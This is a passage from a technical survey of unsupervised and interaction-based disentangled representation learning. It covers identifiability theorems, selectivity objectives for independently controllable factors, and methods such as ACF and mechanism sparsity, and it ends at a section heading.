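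With nonlinear decoders, the columns of the Jacobian replace the columns of W. Each column describes how the image changes when one latent dimension changes slightly, and two columns are orthogonal when their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives that the encoder's independent noise pushes the columns towards orthogonality. Allen finds that the exact relationship holds only on average over the noisy codes and also involves the decoder's curvature. This may be why VAEs separate factors in some runs but not in others.

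*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tested the explanation by removing the restriction, giving a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution with the same architecture and training procedure. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. If independence alone were responsible for the separation, the scores should have risen, because the flexible model can match the independent reference distribution more closely. The independent noise therefore contributes to separation, although the dSprites score was low even with it.

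### Is orthogonality enough?

Several theorems make this tendency an explicit assumption about how the factors produce images. Buchholz and colleagues proved that independent factors are identifiable if the map from factors to images preserves angles, under some technical conditions and with the usual exception for Gaussian factors. For the larger class of maps with orthogonal Jacobian columns, they proved only local identifiability, which means that the true solution cannot be gradually deformed into a false one, though a false one may still exist further away. Assuming only that the map preserves volume does not guarantee even local identifiability.

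*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reaches a stronger conclusion by adding conditions. Orthogonal columns identify the factors if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or if the factors are dependent but every combination of their values can occur. Both results require the map to be very smooth (real-analytic) and exclude certain effects that appear only when several factors change together.

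The paper uses a ball on a rectangular field to show why a condition on combinations is needed. The ball's position could be described by x and y, or by distance and direction from a fixed point, and both descriptions have orthogonal columns. But every combination of x and y can occur, while some distances are possible only in some directions, so the condition favours x and y. On a round field, that condition alone would favour distance and direction from the centre, so the choice between descriptions depends on the shape of the field as well as on how the ball moves.

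The paper also reports results from 720 models trained on artificial data built to meet the assumptions. Models trained without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data but didn't recover the factors, while those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly. This supports the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that photographs meet the assumptions.

### Equal steps in code and image

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) makes a stricter assumption, local isometry, under which a small step of size ε in the factors also changes the image by ε, measured as the distance between lists of pixel values. Equivalently, the Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I. The paper also assumes that the factors are non-Gaussian.

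Isometry and non-Gaussianity exclude different false codes. The four-step construction for uniform factors stretches some regions and squeezes others, so equal steps in the new code no longer produce equal changes in the image. Isometry rules out this construction and leaves only shifts, rotations and reflections. Non-Gaussianity then rules out the rotations that mix factors, as it does in ordinary ICA.

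Their algorithm follows the same order, first comparing each image with its nearest neighbours to recover the factors up to a linear mixture, then applying ICA to undo the mixture. On 3,000 images of a white square in different positions, it recovered the horizontal and vertical coordinates. It also recovered the two factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, in each of eight sets of realistic images produced by the image generator StyleGAN2. On one cat set, the mean correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

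Horan and colleagues sampled the factors uniformly, which guaranteed non-Gaussianity. They drew the factors from StyleGAN2's internal code. Isometry was probably easier to satisfy there than in photographs, because StyleGAN2's training encourages equal steps in the code to change the image by equal amounts. They also sampled very densely, using 3,000 images for only two factors. Covering ten factors equally densely, with about 55 values of each, would take more than 10¹⁷ images. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give misleading results when sampling is sparser.

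### Pairs of images that share factors

Another approach changes the data instead of restricting the map. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that differ in only some factors, without telling the learner which ones.

Suppose the square slides sideways between two images. The code (x, y, c) changes in one number, but (x + y, x − y, c) changes in two. If many pairs differ in only one factor, a mixed code cannot reproduce the pattern of changes. The paper's theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, reversible map to images. It also assumes that the number of changed factors is fixed and known, and that the sets of shared factors vary enough to single out each factor. For example, two shared sets that overlap only in x single out x.

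The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates the number of changed factors for each pair:

1. Encode both images, which gives two bell curves for each latent dimension.
2. For each dimension, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two curves.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence.
4. Average the two curves in every dimension below the threshold, so that both images share one value there.
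5. Reconstruct both images and train with the usual VAE objective.

If the divergences are 0.1, 4.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 2.05. The model averages the first and third dimensions, so only the second can represent the difference between the images.

In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including MPI3D's photographs of a robotic arm, models trained on pairs of images clearly beat those trained on single images. The pair-trained models remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to choose the best single-image models. Reconstruction error on pairs was a useful guide for choosing among the pair-trained models, so selection no longer needed labels. Ada-GVAE worked best when few factors changed between the two images in a pair.

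These pairs were made by resampling recorded factors, which guaranteed that at least one factor stayed the same within each pair. Pairs from ordinary video might not have that guarantee. A passing cloud, for example, can change the brightness, colour and shadows of everything in view at once.

### Change over time

Nearby video frames are a natural source of such pairs if, as Bengio and colleagues suggested, only a few factors change from one moment to the next. This assumption is about how scenes change, not how often each one occurs.

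Time order alone is not enough to identify the factors. If x and y are Gaussian with equal variance, and both change by independent Gaussian steps of equal variance, the rotated coordinates have exactly the same statistics. Sparse steps make it possible to distinguish the original coordinates from the rotated ones, because a change in only x or only y changes both rotated coordinates.

Other methods use different patterns in time. A 2016 method by Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka divides a recording into segments and relies on the factors' distributions differing between them. Hyvärinen describes it in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, as their first identifiable approach to nonlinear ICA.

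### An extra variable

The segment number in that method is an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside each image that affects how the factors are distributed. Other examples are the time of day and the place where someone took a photograph. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) extended the idea beyond time segments, and later work built it into a VAE. According to the summary in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), the factors must be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that variable must change their distributions sufficiently.

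The rotated Gaussian example shows why this helps. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in the morning. In the afternoon, the variance of z₁ rises to 4 and that of z₂ stays at 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is then 0 in the morning and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the afternoon. A learner given the time of day can reject the rotated code because its dimensions are dependent in the afternoon.

Ruling out nonlinear mixtures takes more variety. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, notes that the standard theorems need more than 2d different conditions for d Gaussian factors, so the square's three factors need at least seven. The auxiliary variable doesn't have to reveal any factor's value, but someone must record it, and the factors must vary with it in enough different ways.

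### Recent guarantees without labels

Wu shows that a learner does not always need the recorded variable. In Wu's setting, the factors come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and nobody records which cluster produced which observation. The map from factors to observations has finitely many pieces, each linear up to a shift, as in many neural networks. The pieces need not join up, and different factor values may produce the same observation.

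The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, may leave the whole mixture unchanged. This excludes two equally common, identical clusters, because reflecting the space would swap them. Second, each piece of the map must have a visible boundary where it alone starts or stops contributing to the observations. Third, no two combinations of cluster and piece may produce the same Gaussian distribution of observations. If the factors are also independent within each cluster, the data determine them up to order, scale and shift.

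Two clusters are generally enough, far fewer than the recorded conditions in the earlier theorems. But Wu's proof assumes that each observation has as many numbers as there are factors. An image of the square has 12,288 numbers and only three factors, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

The 2025 framework of Matthes and colleagues identifies factors by how they act on the observation. It unifies several earlier results, including ones for objects that affect different pixels, and covers some maps that are not invertible. It does not require the factors to be statistically independent, so it better suits correlated factors such as being a banana and being yellow. The factors must still act through separate mechanisms, and shadows or objects that partly hide one another could violate some versions of this condition.

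### What remains possible

The 2019 theorem shows that no method can recover the factors from independent, unlabelled snapshots for every process that could have produced them. More data, a larger network or a better measure of independence would not change this. The theorem does not rule out learning from video, paired images or recordings made under different conditions, even if the learner never acts. It also does not rule out learning from snapshots when an assumption about the map is true.

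Snapshots alone can't fully confirm such an assumption, since the same images could come from a world with different factors. If a piece were spread uniformly over a chessboard, Horan and colleagues' method would recover x and y. If it were spread uniformly over a diamond-shaped region instead, the method would recover the two diagonals, because those would be the independent coordinates. But a player needs to know about rows for a rook and diagonals for a bishop, whatever region the positions were sampled from. An agent that could move the piece would have more evidence, because it could see what each action changed.

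## The argument from independent control

To "carve nature at its joints" is to divide the world where it already has divisions. The metaphor comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which warns against hacking off parts "like a clumsy butcher" (in the translation used by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*). A cook who cuts through a chicken's thigh instead of its hip joint splits a bone. For the coloured square, the code (x, y, c) seems to follow the joints better than (x + y, x − y, c) does. Unlabelled snapshots aren't enough to determine which code follows them without further assumptions, but an agent could look for the joints by finding out what it can move separately.

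### From control to tasks

Bengio and colleagues proposed this idea in early 2017. An overlapping group developed it in *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) and then in the 2018 paper by Thomas and colleagues. As an argument about tasks, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For some factors, an agent has a policy that changes that factor and leaves the others almost unchanged.
2. A factor of this kind is a real division in the environment, not just one of many possible ways to describe it.
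3. Tasks consist of bringing about such changes.
4. So the features that an agent can control separately are the ones that tasks need.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly state the first premise for "some" factors, and Thomas and colleagues state it for most. The papers come close to stating the second when they propose to identify the factors behind the data by working out what the agent can control. They leave the third mostly implicit. *Independently Controllable Factors* comes closest to stating it when it describes control as a particularly important causal relationship between an agent and its surroundings.

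Bengio and colleagues also compare their assumptions to regularisers, meaning preferences that narrow a hard learning problem and can help even when they are not strictly true. The training method can therefore be useful despite counterexamples to the premises, but those counterexamples limit what its successes can show about natural tasks.

### Selectivity

The method trains an autoencoder with K features, f₁ to f_K, alongside K policies, π₁ to π_K. Each policy should change its own feature and no other. To measure this, Bengio and colleagues define the selectivity of feature k as

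sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ],

where s is the observation before action a, s′ is the observation after it, and the average runs over the action's possible outcomes. Selectivity is 1 if only feature k changes and 0 if feature k stays the same while others change.

Suppose the agent pushes the square one place to the right. In the code (x, y, c), only the first number changes, so its selectivity is 1. In (x + y, x − y, c), the first two numbers both change by 1, so each has a selectivity of 1/2.

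The joint objective, which training minimises, is

E_s[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σₖ E_s[Σₐ πₖ(a|s) log sel(s, a, k)].

The first part is the autoencoder's usual reconstruction error. The second rewards selectivity, and λ sets their relative weight. Scrambling the code leaves the first part unchanged but usually makes the second worse.

The logarithm discourages solutions that leave a feature nearly unchanged. Two features that always change together might have selectivities of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 0.99 and 0.01 if one of them hardly moves. Both pairs add up to 1, but their logarithms add up to −1.39 and −4.62, respectively. *Independently Controllable Factors* uses plain selectivity and mentions the logarithm as an option that may make training easier.

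At each step, training first adjusts the encoder and decoder to reconstruct an observation. Then, for each feature, it adjusts the encoder and the matching policy to increase selectivity. Selectivity serves as the policy's reward, so the agent needs no external task or reward.

### The square and the two digits

In the first experiment, the agent pushed a 2 × 2 square around a grid of 12 × 12 pixels. The model had four features and used a directed version of selectivity, which rewards a policy for raising its feature but not for lowering it. Two features learned to track the square's x position, one rising as the square moved right and the other rising as it moved left. The other two tracked its y position in the same way. An ordinary autoencoder also reconstructed the images properly, but did not learn separate coordinates.

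This code is modular but not compact, because each coordinate takes up two features. Selectivity could not be perfect either, since a push to the right raises one x feature and lowers the other. The two therefore can't both have a selectivity above 1/2 for the same step.

*Independently Controllable Factors* reports that the method still recovered x and y under noise, when the environment ignored the agent's action or replaced it with a random one up to half the time. Bengio and colleagues also tried an environment with two identical "move down" actions. The policy for moving down could use either one, and the duplicate did not create an extra factor.

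A second environment contained two handwritten MNIST digits, each with its own four movement actions. One digit was always odd and the other always even, so the encoder could tell them apart. This time the researchers removed the reconstruction error and trained on selectivity alone. For each of the four coordinates, at least one feature still varied almost linearly with it, although learning was slower than with reconstruction. Selectivity can therefore separate factors without an autoencoder, at least when the agent controls everything that varies.

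In both environments, the actions moved things horizontally and vertically, and the researchers checked whether the features matched horizontal and vertical position. The results can't show whether the method found divisions in the environment or in the controls, because the two were the same.

### Factors as directions of change

A numbered list of features suits a scene that always contains the same few objects. For other scenes, *Independently Controllable Factors* and the 2018 paper replace the number k with a vector φ, which describes a direction of change in the code. In the 2018 version, the agent takes four steps:

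1. It encodes the current observation as h.
2. A network takes h and some random noise and produces a vector φ.
3. A policy π_φ acts for one or more steps, and the agent encodes the result as h′.
4. A score A(h′, h, φ) measures how well the actual change, h′ − h, matches φ.

One such score is exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖²/2σ²), which is highest when the change equals φ. Selectivity then compares the chosen vector with others that the network could have produced:

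S(h, φ) = E[log( A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ′[A(h′, h, φ′)] )].

Suppose the network produces four vectors equally often, one for each direction of movement, and a vector scores 1 if it matches the result and 0 if not. The average score over all four is 1/4, so S = log 4, or 2 bits. If all four policies did the same thing, every vector would match equally well and S would be 0.

Thomas and colleagues prove that the average of S is a lower bound on I(φ; h′|h), the mutual information between the chosen vector and the resulting code, given the starting code. This quantity measures how much an observer who saw both codes could learn about which factor the agent had chosen. Raising S therefore pushes the agent towards factors with distinguishable effects.

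But effects can be distinguishable without having separate latent dimensions. Applying the same reversible transformation to h and h′ leaves mutual information unchanged, so left, right, up and down are as easy to tell apart in (x + y, x − y) as in (x, y). Any preference for particular axes must come from the choice of score or from restrictions on φ. The score above doesn't favor any axes, because rotating the code and φ together leaves every distance unchanged.

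The tests used MazeBase, a collection of simple two-dimensional games. The agent was a red circle in a 64 × 64-pixel maze and did not have to win. To make the factors harder to separate, the researchers added a second "up" action and a combined "down and left" action. With a code of only two numbers, the model learned four clusters of changes, one each for left, right, up and down. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster. "Down and left" formed no significant cluster of its own, because the factors for down and for left already accounted for it. Adding a learned change to the code and decoding the result produced a picture of the agent in its new position.

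*Independently Controllable Factors* describes these changes as lying at the corners of a hypercube. For a two-number code, the corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a step right and a step up would each change both numbers. The model would then have separated the directions of movement but not the latent dimensions, much like the rotated code that scores 0 for DCI disentanglement.

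Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that "our learning algorithm is unstable". The network that produces φ often collapsed, generating only some of the possible changes. Policies tended to settle on a single action too early, and the model had many settings to tune. Thomas and colleagues suggest that their independence requirement may be too strict.

The collapse also affected multi-step policies, although some of them worked. In a small maze, one policy appeared to move the agent down two places and then flip a switch repeatedly. When a random action moved the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back.

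### A diagonal joystick

According to the second premise, independent control is evidence of a division in the environment. We can test this by keeping the square and the grid but changing the controls. The new joystick has two levers. The first moves the square by (1, 1) and the second by (1, −1), and each also works in reverse.

| Action | Change in x | Change in y | Change in x + y | Change in x − y |
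|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lever | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second lever | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each lever changes x and y by the same amount, so x and y each have a selectivity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The first lever gives x + y a selectivity of 2/(2 + 0) = 1, and the second does the same for x − y. The logarithms add up to −1.39 for the code (x, y) and 0 for (x + y, x − y), so the objective favours the diagonal code. The square, the grid and the pictures are the same as before, so the favoured code reflects how the action set is divided.

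One could reply that the diagonals are the true factors for an agent with this joystick, and they are the best features for planning movements. To move the square six places right and two up, x + y must rise by 8 and x − y by 4, so the agent needs four pulls of the first lever and two of the second. The diagonal code gives these numbers directly. But if the task is to get the square into the left half, the goal depends only on x, so x describes it better than the diagonals do. The argument from control supports only the features that are best for planning movements.

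A theorem in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the factors a model separates depend on which actions are available. Here the actions are experiments, which reveal an object's fixed properties instead of changing them. One experiment measures the force of gravity on the object, which depends only on its mass m, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on its charge q. The model must predict the results using no more numbers than each experiment requires. If the experimenter can do each experiment alone as well as both together, every code that meets these conditions separates m from q. If the electrical experiment is available only in combination with the gravitational one, the code (m, m + q) also meets them.

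A richer set of actions may not solve this problem. Suppose the square can move like a chess king, with four straight moves and four diagonal ones. The straight moves give x and y a selectivity of 1, and the diagonal moves do the same for x + y and x − y. The two codes tie because each policy can pick the actions that suit its own feature.

Policies with several steps lead to the same result. One pull of each diagonal lever moves the square by (2, 0), which changes only x, but two pulls of the first lever still change only x + y. A richer action set removes the joystick's bias but provides no reason to prefer x and y. Having no preferred axes may be correct on an open floor, because the floor doesn't favour any pair.

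A tie is harder to accept when the features are position and colour. Suppose one button moves the square right, changing its position x, another advances its hue c, and a third does both. The third button changes x but not c − x, and the second changes c − x but not x. The code (x, c − x), with values that wrap around a circle, therefore gets a perfect score, as does (x, c). Counting how many features each button changes doesn't break the tie, because in both codes two buttons change one feature and one button changes two. To prefer (x, c), a learner would need other evidence, such as how position and colour change when the agent does nothing.

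Philosophers of science have studied the same problem. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, starts from Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe one causal system equally well. Eberhardt extends the result to linear models and asks how far the ability to intervene helps in choosing between the two sets. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria based on an account of causation in terms of interventions.

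Asking what someone could change separately sometimes improves a description. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. The post treats them as having opposite effects on heart disease. Studies that raise total cholesterol through diet could then disagree, because one diet might mainly raise LDL and another HDL. Replacing the total with its two components makes the results consistent. Control helps here because it exposes a variable that lumps two things together, but this doesn't show that every division an agent's actions happen to make is a natural one.

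### Weather, doors and walls

The third premise fits some tasks well, such as pushing a square to a target, but fits others badly. Recognising a face or forecasting rain does not require changing anything in the scene. Even when a task does involve changing something, success often depends on things outside the agent's control. For example, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the weather, and the way out of a room depends on where the door is.

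A factor can also be controllable without mattering to a task. An agent that can repaint the square controls its colour, but colour is irrelevant to getting the square into the left half. Controllable features can therefore include factors that a task doesn't need and leave out factors that it does.

*Independently Controllable Factors* states that its method separates only what the agent controls directly, so it can't account for background changes or the influence of other agents. *From Pixels to Factors* works within a similar limit, leaving out properties of its lamp such as weight and shape.

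*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018) found that the model of Thomas and colleagues did not encode objects the agent couldn't control, although the reconstruction error should in principle make it do so. Sawada's agent moved a small square among randomly moving obstacles, and touching an obstacle sent the square back to its starting point. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed both the square and the obstacles, while the model of Thomas and colleagues reconstructed only the square. That model had four features for four actions, and selectivity tied all four features to the square's movements.

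Sawada's solution adds a second autoencoder for the obstacles. The two decoders' outputs add up to the final image, and the selectivity reward applies only to the first network. At first, the wrong network rebuilt the square in some runs. Sawada then trained the first network alone, so that it learned to ignore the obstacles, before training both together. With one obstacle, each of the first network's four features had an absolute correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with one of the square's coordinates and close to zero with the other.

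In a version of the experiment with a reward for reaching a goal, Sawada's model took fewer steps than an ordinary autoencoder and the original selectivity model. But its code had eight numbers, while theirs had four each, so its advantage may have come partly from storing more information.

Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, use prediction instead of selectivity. Their encoder splits its code into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. One network predicts the next controllable part from the whole current code and the agent's action. Another predicts the next uncontrollable part from the current uncontrollable part alone. Without the action as an input, this second network predicts action-dependent information poorly, which discourages the encoder from storing such information in the uncontrollable part. One added penalty removes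 traces of uncontrollable information from the controllable part, and another stops the encoder from giving every image the same code.

The network that predicts the agent's movement also needs the uncontrollable part, which includes the walls, because a step right has no effect if a wall is in the way.

Kooi and colleagues tested the method on mazes and on a game in which a ball falls regardless of how the player moves the paddle. In plots of the codes, the controllable part showed the position of the agent or paddle, and the other part showed the walls or the ball.

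The researchers then gave the agent a task in mazes drawn from more than 25 million possible layouts. It lost 0.1 points for each ordinary step and gained 1 for reaching a key. An agent that learned from the separated code did about as well as one whose encoder was trained only on the task. It did better than either of these when it also planned three steps ahead, using only the controllable part and holding the walls fixed. Separating the two parts therefore helped, but the planner relied on the researchers' knowledge that walls never move.

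The method also drops much of what "independent" meant in the original argument. It separates the agent's position from the walls, but its objective does not favour x and y over a rotated pair of coordinates. Kooi and colleagues chose the size of each part of the representation by estimating how many numbers it needed, and tuned the training settings by looking at plots. They acknowledge that controllability may be a matter of degree in more complex environments.

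Researchers are still building on this division. *CausalDreamer* (2026), a model that learns to predict how an environment will change, groups content by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the controllable groups captured the effects of the agent's actions.

### Coupled factors and changing objects

Sometimes no policy can change one factor without changing others. A driver can't hold a new speed without changing the car's position, and a robot can't push a cup without moving its own arm. If a rod joins two squares, their positions always change together. Selectivity would then favour one feature for the pair's shared position. That is sensible while the rod is intact, but if it breaks, the squares can move separately and one shared feature is no longer enough.

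Longer policies solve some of these problems. Suppose an agent stands two steps from a switch. Walking over and flipping it changes the agent's position by 2 and the switch by 1, so the switch has a selectivity of 1/3. If the agent then walks back to where it started, only the switch has changed overall, so its selectivity is 1. A method that looked only one step ahead would miss this unless the agent was already standing on the switch.

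Walking back does not help when one factor causes another, as when turning up a heater warms the room. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), an action can count as an intervention on one variable even if it changes others as a result, as long as it does not alter how they depend on the first. Selectivity is stricter, because it penalises the heater's feature when the room warms. Selectivity therefore favours factors that do not affect one another, but many tasks depend on such effects.

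A varying number of objects causes a different problem. If a scene always contains a red circle and a green rectangle, feature 3 can stand for the circle's colour, but if objects come and go, a feature's number no longer has a fixed meaning. Bengio and colleagues point out that the policy and the code then need a shared way to refer to a particular object.

The later papers attempt to name factors with vectors. The network produces each vector φ from the current scene, so φ can act as a name for something like "the light switch in this room". *Independently Controllable Factors* concedes that this approach leaves a fundamental problem of representation unsolved.

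Acting can help an agent tell identical objects apart. If two identical squares each have their own joystick, the agent can learn which joystick moves which square by nudging one joystick, which it couldn't learn from a single picture. But the encoder f(s) takes only the current picture as input, so it can't use this information unless the agent also has a memory.

### Symmetries and interaction

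The symmetry definition of disentanglement by Higgins and colleagues is also a reason to want an agent that acts, because it depends on how transformations change the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2019) proves that still images cannot determine those changes.

For example, suppose a button cycles a square through six hues. In one world the order is red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. In another it is red, green, yellow, blue, cyan, magenta. Both worlds contain the same six pictures, equally often. The linear version of the definition places the hues around a circle so that each press turns the code by 60°, so the two worlds need different arrangements. Someone could find the right arrangement by pressing the button a few times, but not from the pictures alone.

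This result is narrower than the argument from control. It shows that a learner needs to know which events follow which, and the learner might also get this from a recording of someone else pressing the button, if the recording included the presses. The result does not show which tasks the learned features would help with.

Many actions are not symmetries, because a symmetry must be reversible. Breaking a glass, for example, cannot be undone. Even on the ordinary grid, pushes are not always reversible. If the square is already at the right-hand edge, a push to the right does nothing, and a push to the left then moves it to a new place instead of undoing the first push.

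Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained models on observations from before and after each action. These observations contained information about how each action changed the world, but the models learned a separated code only when the researchers built in a block structure, which lets each kind of action change only its own part of the code. The separated code gave only a modest advantage when the task was to work out which action had connected two observations.

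## Recovering controllable variables from pixels

Thomas and colleagues trained policies to change one feature at a time, and the training was unstable. Rafael Rodriguez-Sanchez, Cameron Allen and George Konidaris introduced a newer method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), in *From Pixels to Factors*. ACF needs no such policies. It uses recorded images and actions to compare what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. The 2026 journal version of the paper is the most direct recent test of whether a learner can find independently controllable factors in images, because it scores the learned representation against known factors and then uses it for planning.

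### Factored Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. In a factored Markov decision process, each state is a list of K factors, and the transition function is a product with one term per factor:

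T(s′|s, a) = Πᵢ Tᵢ(s′ᵢ | pa(s′ᵢ), a).

Here pa(s′ᵢ) stands for the parents of factor i, the current factors that help to predict its next value.

The model is much smaller when each factor has few parents. Ten on/off factors have 1,024 possible states, so a full table for one action contains more than a million probabilities. If each factor has two parents, ten tables with four probabilities each are enough, or 40 numbers. Learning and planning algorithms have used this structure since the 1990s, but people had to specify the factors by hand, whereas ACF is designed to learn them from images.

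Factors in such a process can still affect one another. For example, whether a door opens may depend on whether the agent holds a key. Raman (2025), in *Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning*, uses "disentangled" only for the extreme case in which each factor's only parent is itself, which would exclude the door example. ACF allows factors to affect one another and aims for a code that meets the identifiability definition.

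### One switch at a time

The lamp with separate switches for power and colour shows how the comparison works. Suppose that in each step the power changes by itself 5% of the time and the colour 10% of the time, and that pressing the power switch makes a change of power 95% likely. If the lamp starts off and warm, the probabilities for the next step are:

| Next state | Press the power switch | Do nothing | Ratio |
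|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.855 | 0.045 | 19 |
| On, cold | 0.095 | 0.005 | 19 |
| Off, warm | 0.045 | 0.855 | 1/19 |
| Off, cold | 0.005 | 0.095 | 1/19 |

The colour is equally likely to change in both cases, so its probabilities cancel and the ratio depends only on the power. In general, if a₀ means doing nothing and action a affects only factor j, then

T(s′|s, a) / T(s′|s, a₀) = T(s′ⱼ|s, a) / T(s′ⱼ|s, a₀).

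The ratio stays the same when the agent sees images instead of states. Converting a probability density over states into one over images multiplies it by a term that measures how much the rendering stretches or squeezes the space. This term depends on the image but not on the action, so it also cancels from the ratio. A learner can therefore estimate the ratio from pixels without knowing how states are rendered.

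If an action changes two factors at once, the ratio depends on both. This happens when a taxi drives off with a passenger aboard.

### Four losses and no decoder

ACF's encoder turns each image into K numbers. For each latent dimension, a small network computes an energy, a score for how plausible a next value is, given the current code and the action. Adding up the energies and exponentiating the sum gives a quantity proportional to the probability of the next code, so the model has the same product form as a factored process. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

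- The forward loss trains the model to pick out the true next code from a batch of alternatives.
- The inverse loss trains it to work out which action connected two successive codes.
- The ratio loss trains one classifier per action to distinguish transitions that followed that action from transitions that followed others. The classifier uses the difference between the energies under that action and under doing nothing.
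- The policy loss trains a network to estimate how often the data-collecting agent chose each action, so that the classifiers can correct for it.

The forward and inverse losses preserve the information needed to predict what actions do, but they don't determine the axes, because a rotated code can predict equally well. The ratio loss is meant to determine the axes.

### What the theorem assumes

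The paper proves that each latent dimension is a smooth, invertible function of one factor if four conditions hold:

1. The set of states is connected, and both the map from states to images and the learned encoder are smooth and invertible.
2. For each factor, some action affects it in a way that differs enough from how the factor changes by itself.
3. The energies match the true log-probabilities of each latent dimension's next value.
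4. In the learned code, the energies under any action differ from those under doing nothing in at most one latent dimension.

Pushing the coloured square right affects only x, so the ratio for that action varies only with x. By the fourth condition, the ratio also varies with only one latent dimension, so that dimension must depend on x alone. In the mixed code (x + y, x − y, c), x is half the sum of the first two numbers, so the energies of both would have to change, which would violate that condition. Connectedness prevents a latent dimension from representing x in one region and y in another.

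The theorem assumes its fourth condition, that the solution training finds is sparse. It therefore guarantees that a sparse solution is correct, but not that training will produce one. None of the four losses penalises a code for spreading an action's effect over several dimensions. Rodriguez-Sanchez and his co-authors conjecture that the ratio loss encourages sparsity anyway, because the classifiers can tell actions apart more easily if each relies on a different dimension. The diagonal joystick is also still a problem, because its sparse code is (x + y, x − y).

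The first condition does not suit grid worlds, where positions jump from one cell to the next. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) reports a related difficulty. When the lights in its experiment had continuous brightness, its method reliably separated them from the robot arm that could switch them on, but it had trouble when the lights were only on or off.

### Sparse graphs or many actions

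An earlier method builds sparsity into training. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues train a VAE that learns a graph together with the code. The graph has an arrow from an action to each latent dimension that the action affects, and from one latent dimension to another if the first helps to predict the second's next value. A penalty keeps the number of arrows low. If one lever moves the square horizontally and another moves it vertically, the code (x, y) needs two arrows from the levers, while (x + y, x − y) needs four, so the penalty favours (x, y) when both codes fit the data. Lachapelle and colleagues say their theory can loosely be seen as a formal justification for the earlier work on independent control.

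Mechanism sparsity can also recover factors that the agent does not control directly. In the paper's example, a remote control steers a robot, which can push a ball, and both the robot and the ball can collide with a tree. The theorem covers the positions of the robot, ball and tree because the pattern of what affects what is different for each object.

An action may affect several factors, provided that each factor is the only one that some group of actions all affect. Suppose one action affects x and y, another x and c, and a third y and c. The first and second actions share only x, the first and third share only y, and the second and third share only c. The theorem also requires sufficiently varied effects and a learned graph with no more arrows than the true one. The experiments supported the theory, but instead of images they used sets of 20 numbers that a random neural network produced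 from ten artificial factors.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to graphs that do not single out every factor. The theory then predicts which factors may stay mixed. For example, if every action that moves x also moves y, and nothing else distinguishes them, a code might mix x with y but still separate colour. Both versions assume that factors do not affect one another within a time step. This is reasonable for video with a high frame rate, but less so if a robot can knock a ball across the room between two frames.

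BISCUIT, another 2023 method, uses the timing of an agent's interactions. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the agent must interact with each variable in a distinct pattern, so BISCUIT cannot separate two variables that the agent always affects together.

In *I Act Therefore I Am* (September 2026), Liu, Huang and Shi show that A-JEPA can recover factors without sparsity. A-JEPA models predict the next code from the current code and an action, without rebuilding images. The paper proves that such a model can recover d factors, up to order and relabelling, if there are 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently varied effects. This condition is demanding because, with Gaussian noise, the actions must differ in how unpredictable their results are, as well as in where they move things. Pushes that all had the same random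 error would not qualify, although mechanism sparsity can handle that case.

In simulations, the average correlation between matched latent dimensions and factors rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. A-JEPA also matched the recorded factors better than two similar models in four visual control environments. In one environment, a neural network could predict the state from the code of one of the other two models with an R² of 0.989, but that code's matched correlation was only 0.485. Like the rotated code, it contained nearly all the information about the state but mixed the factors across its dimensions.

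### Scores in four worlds

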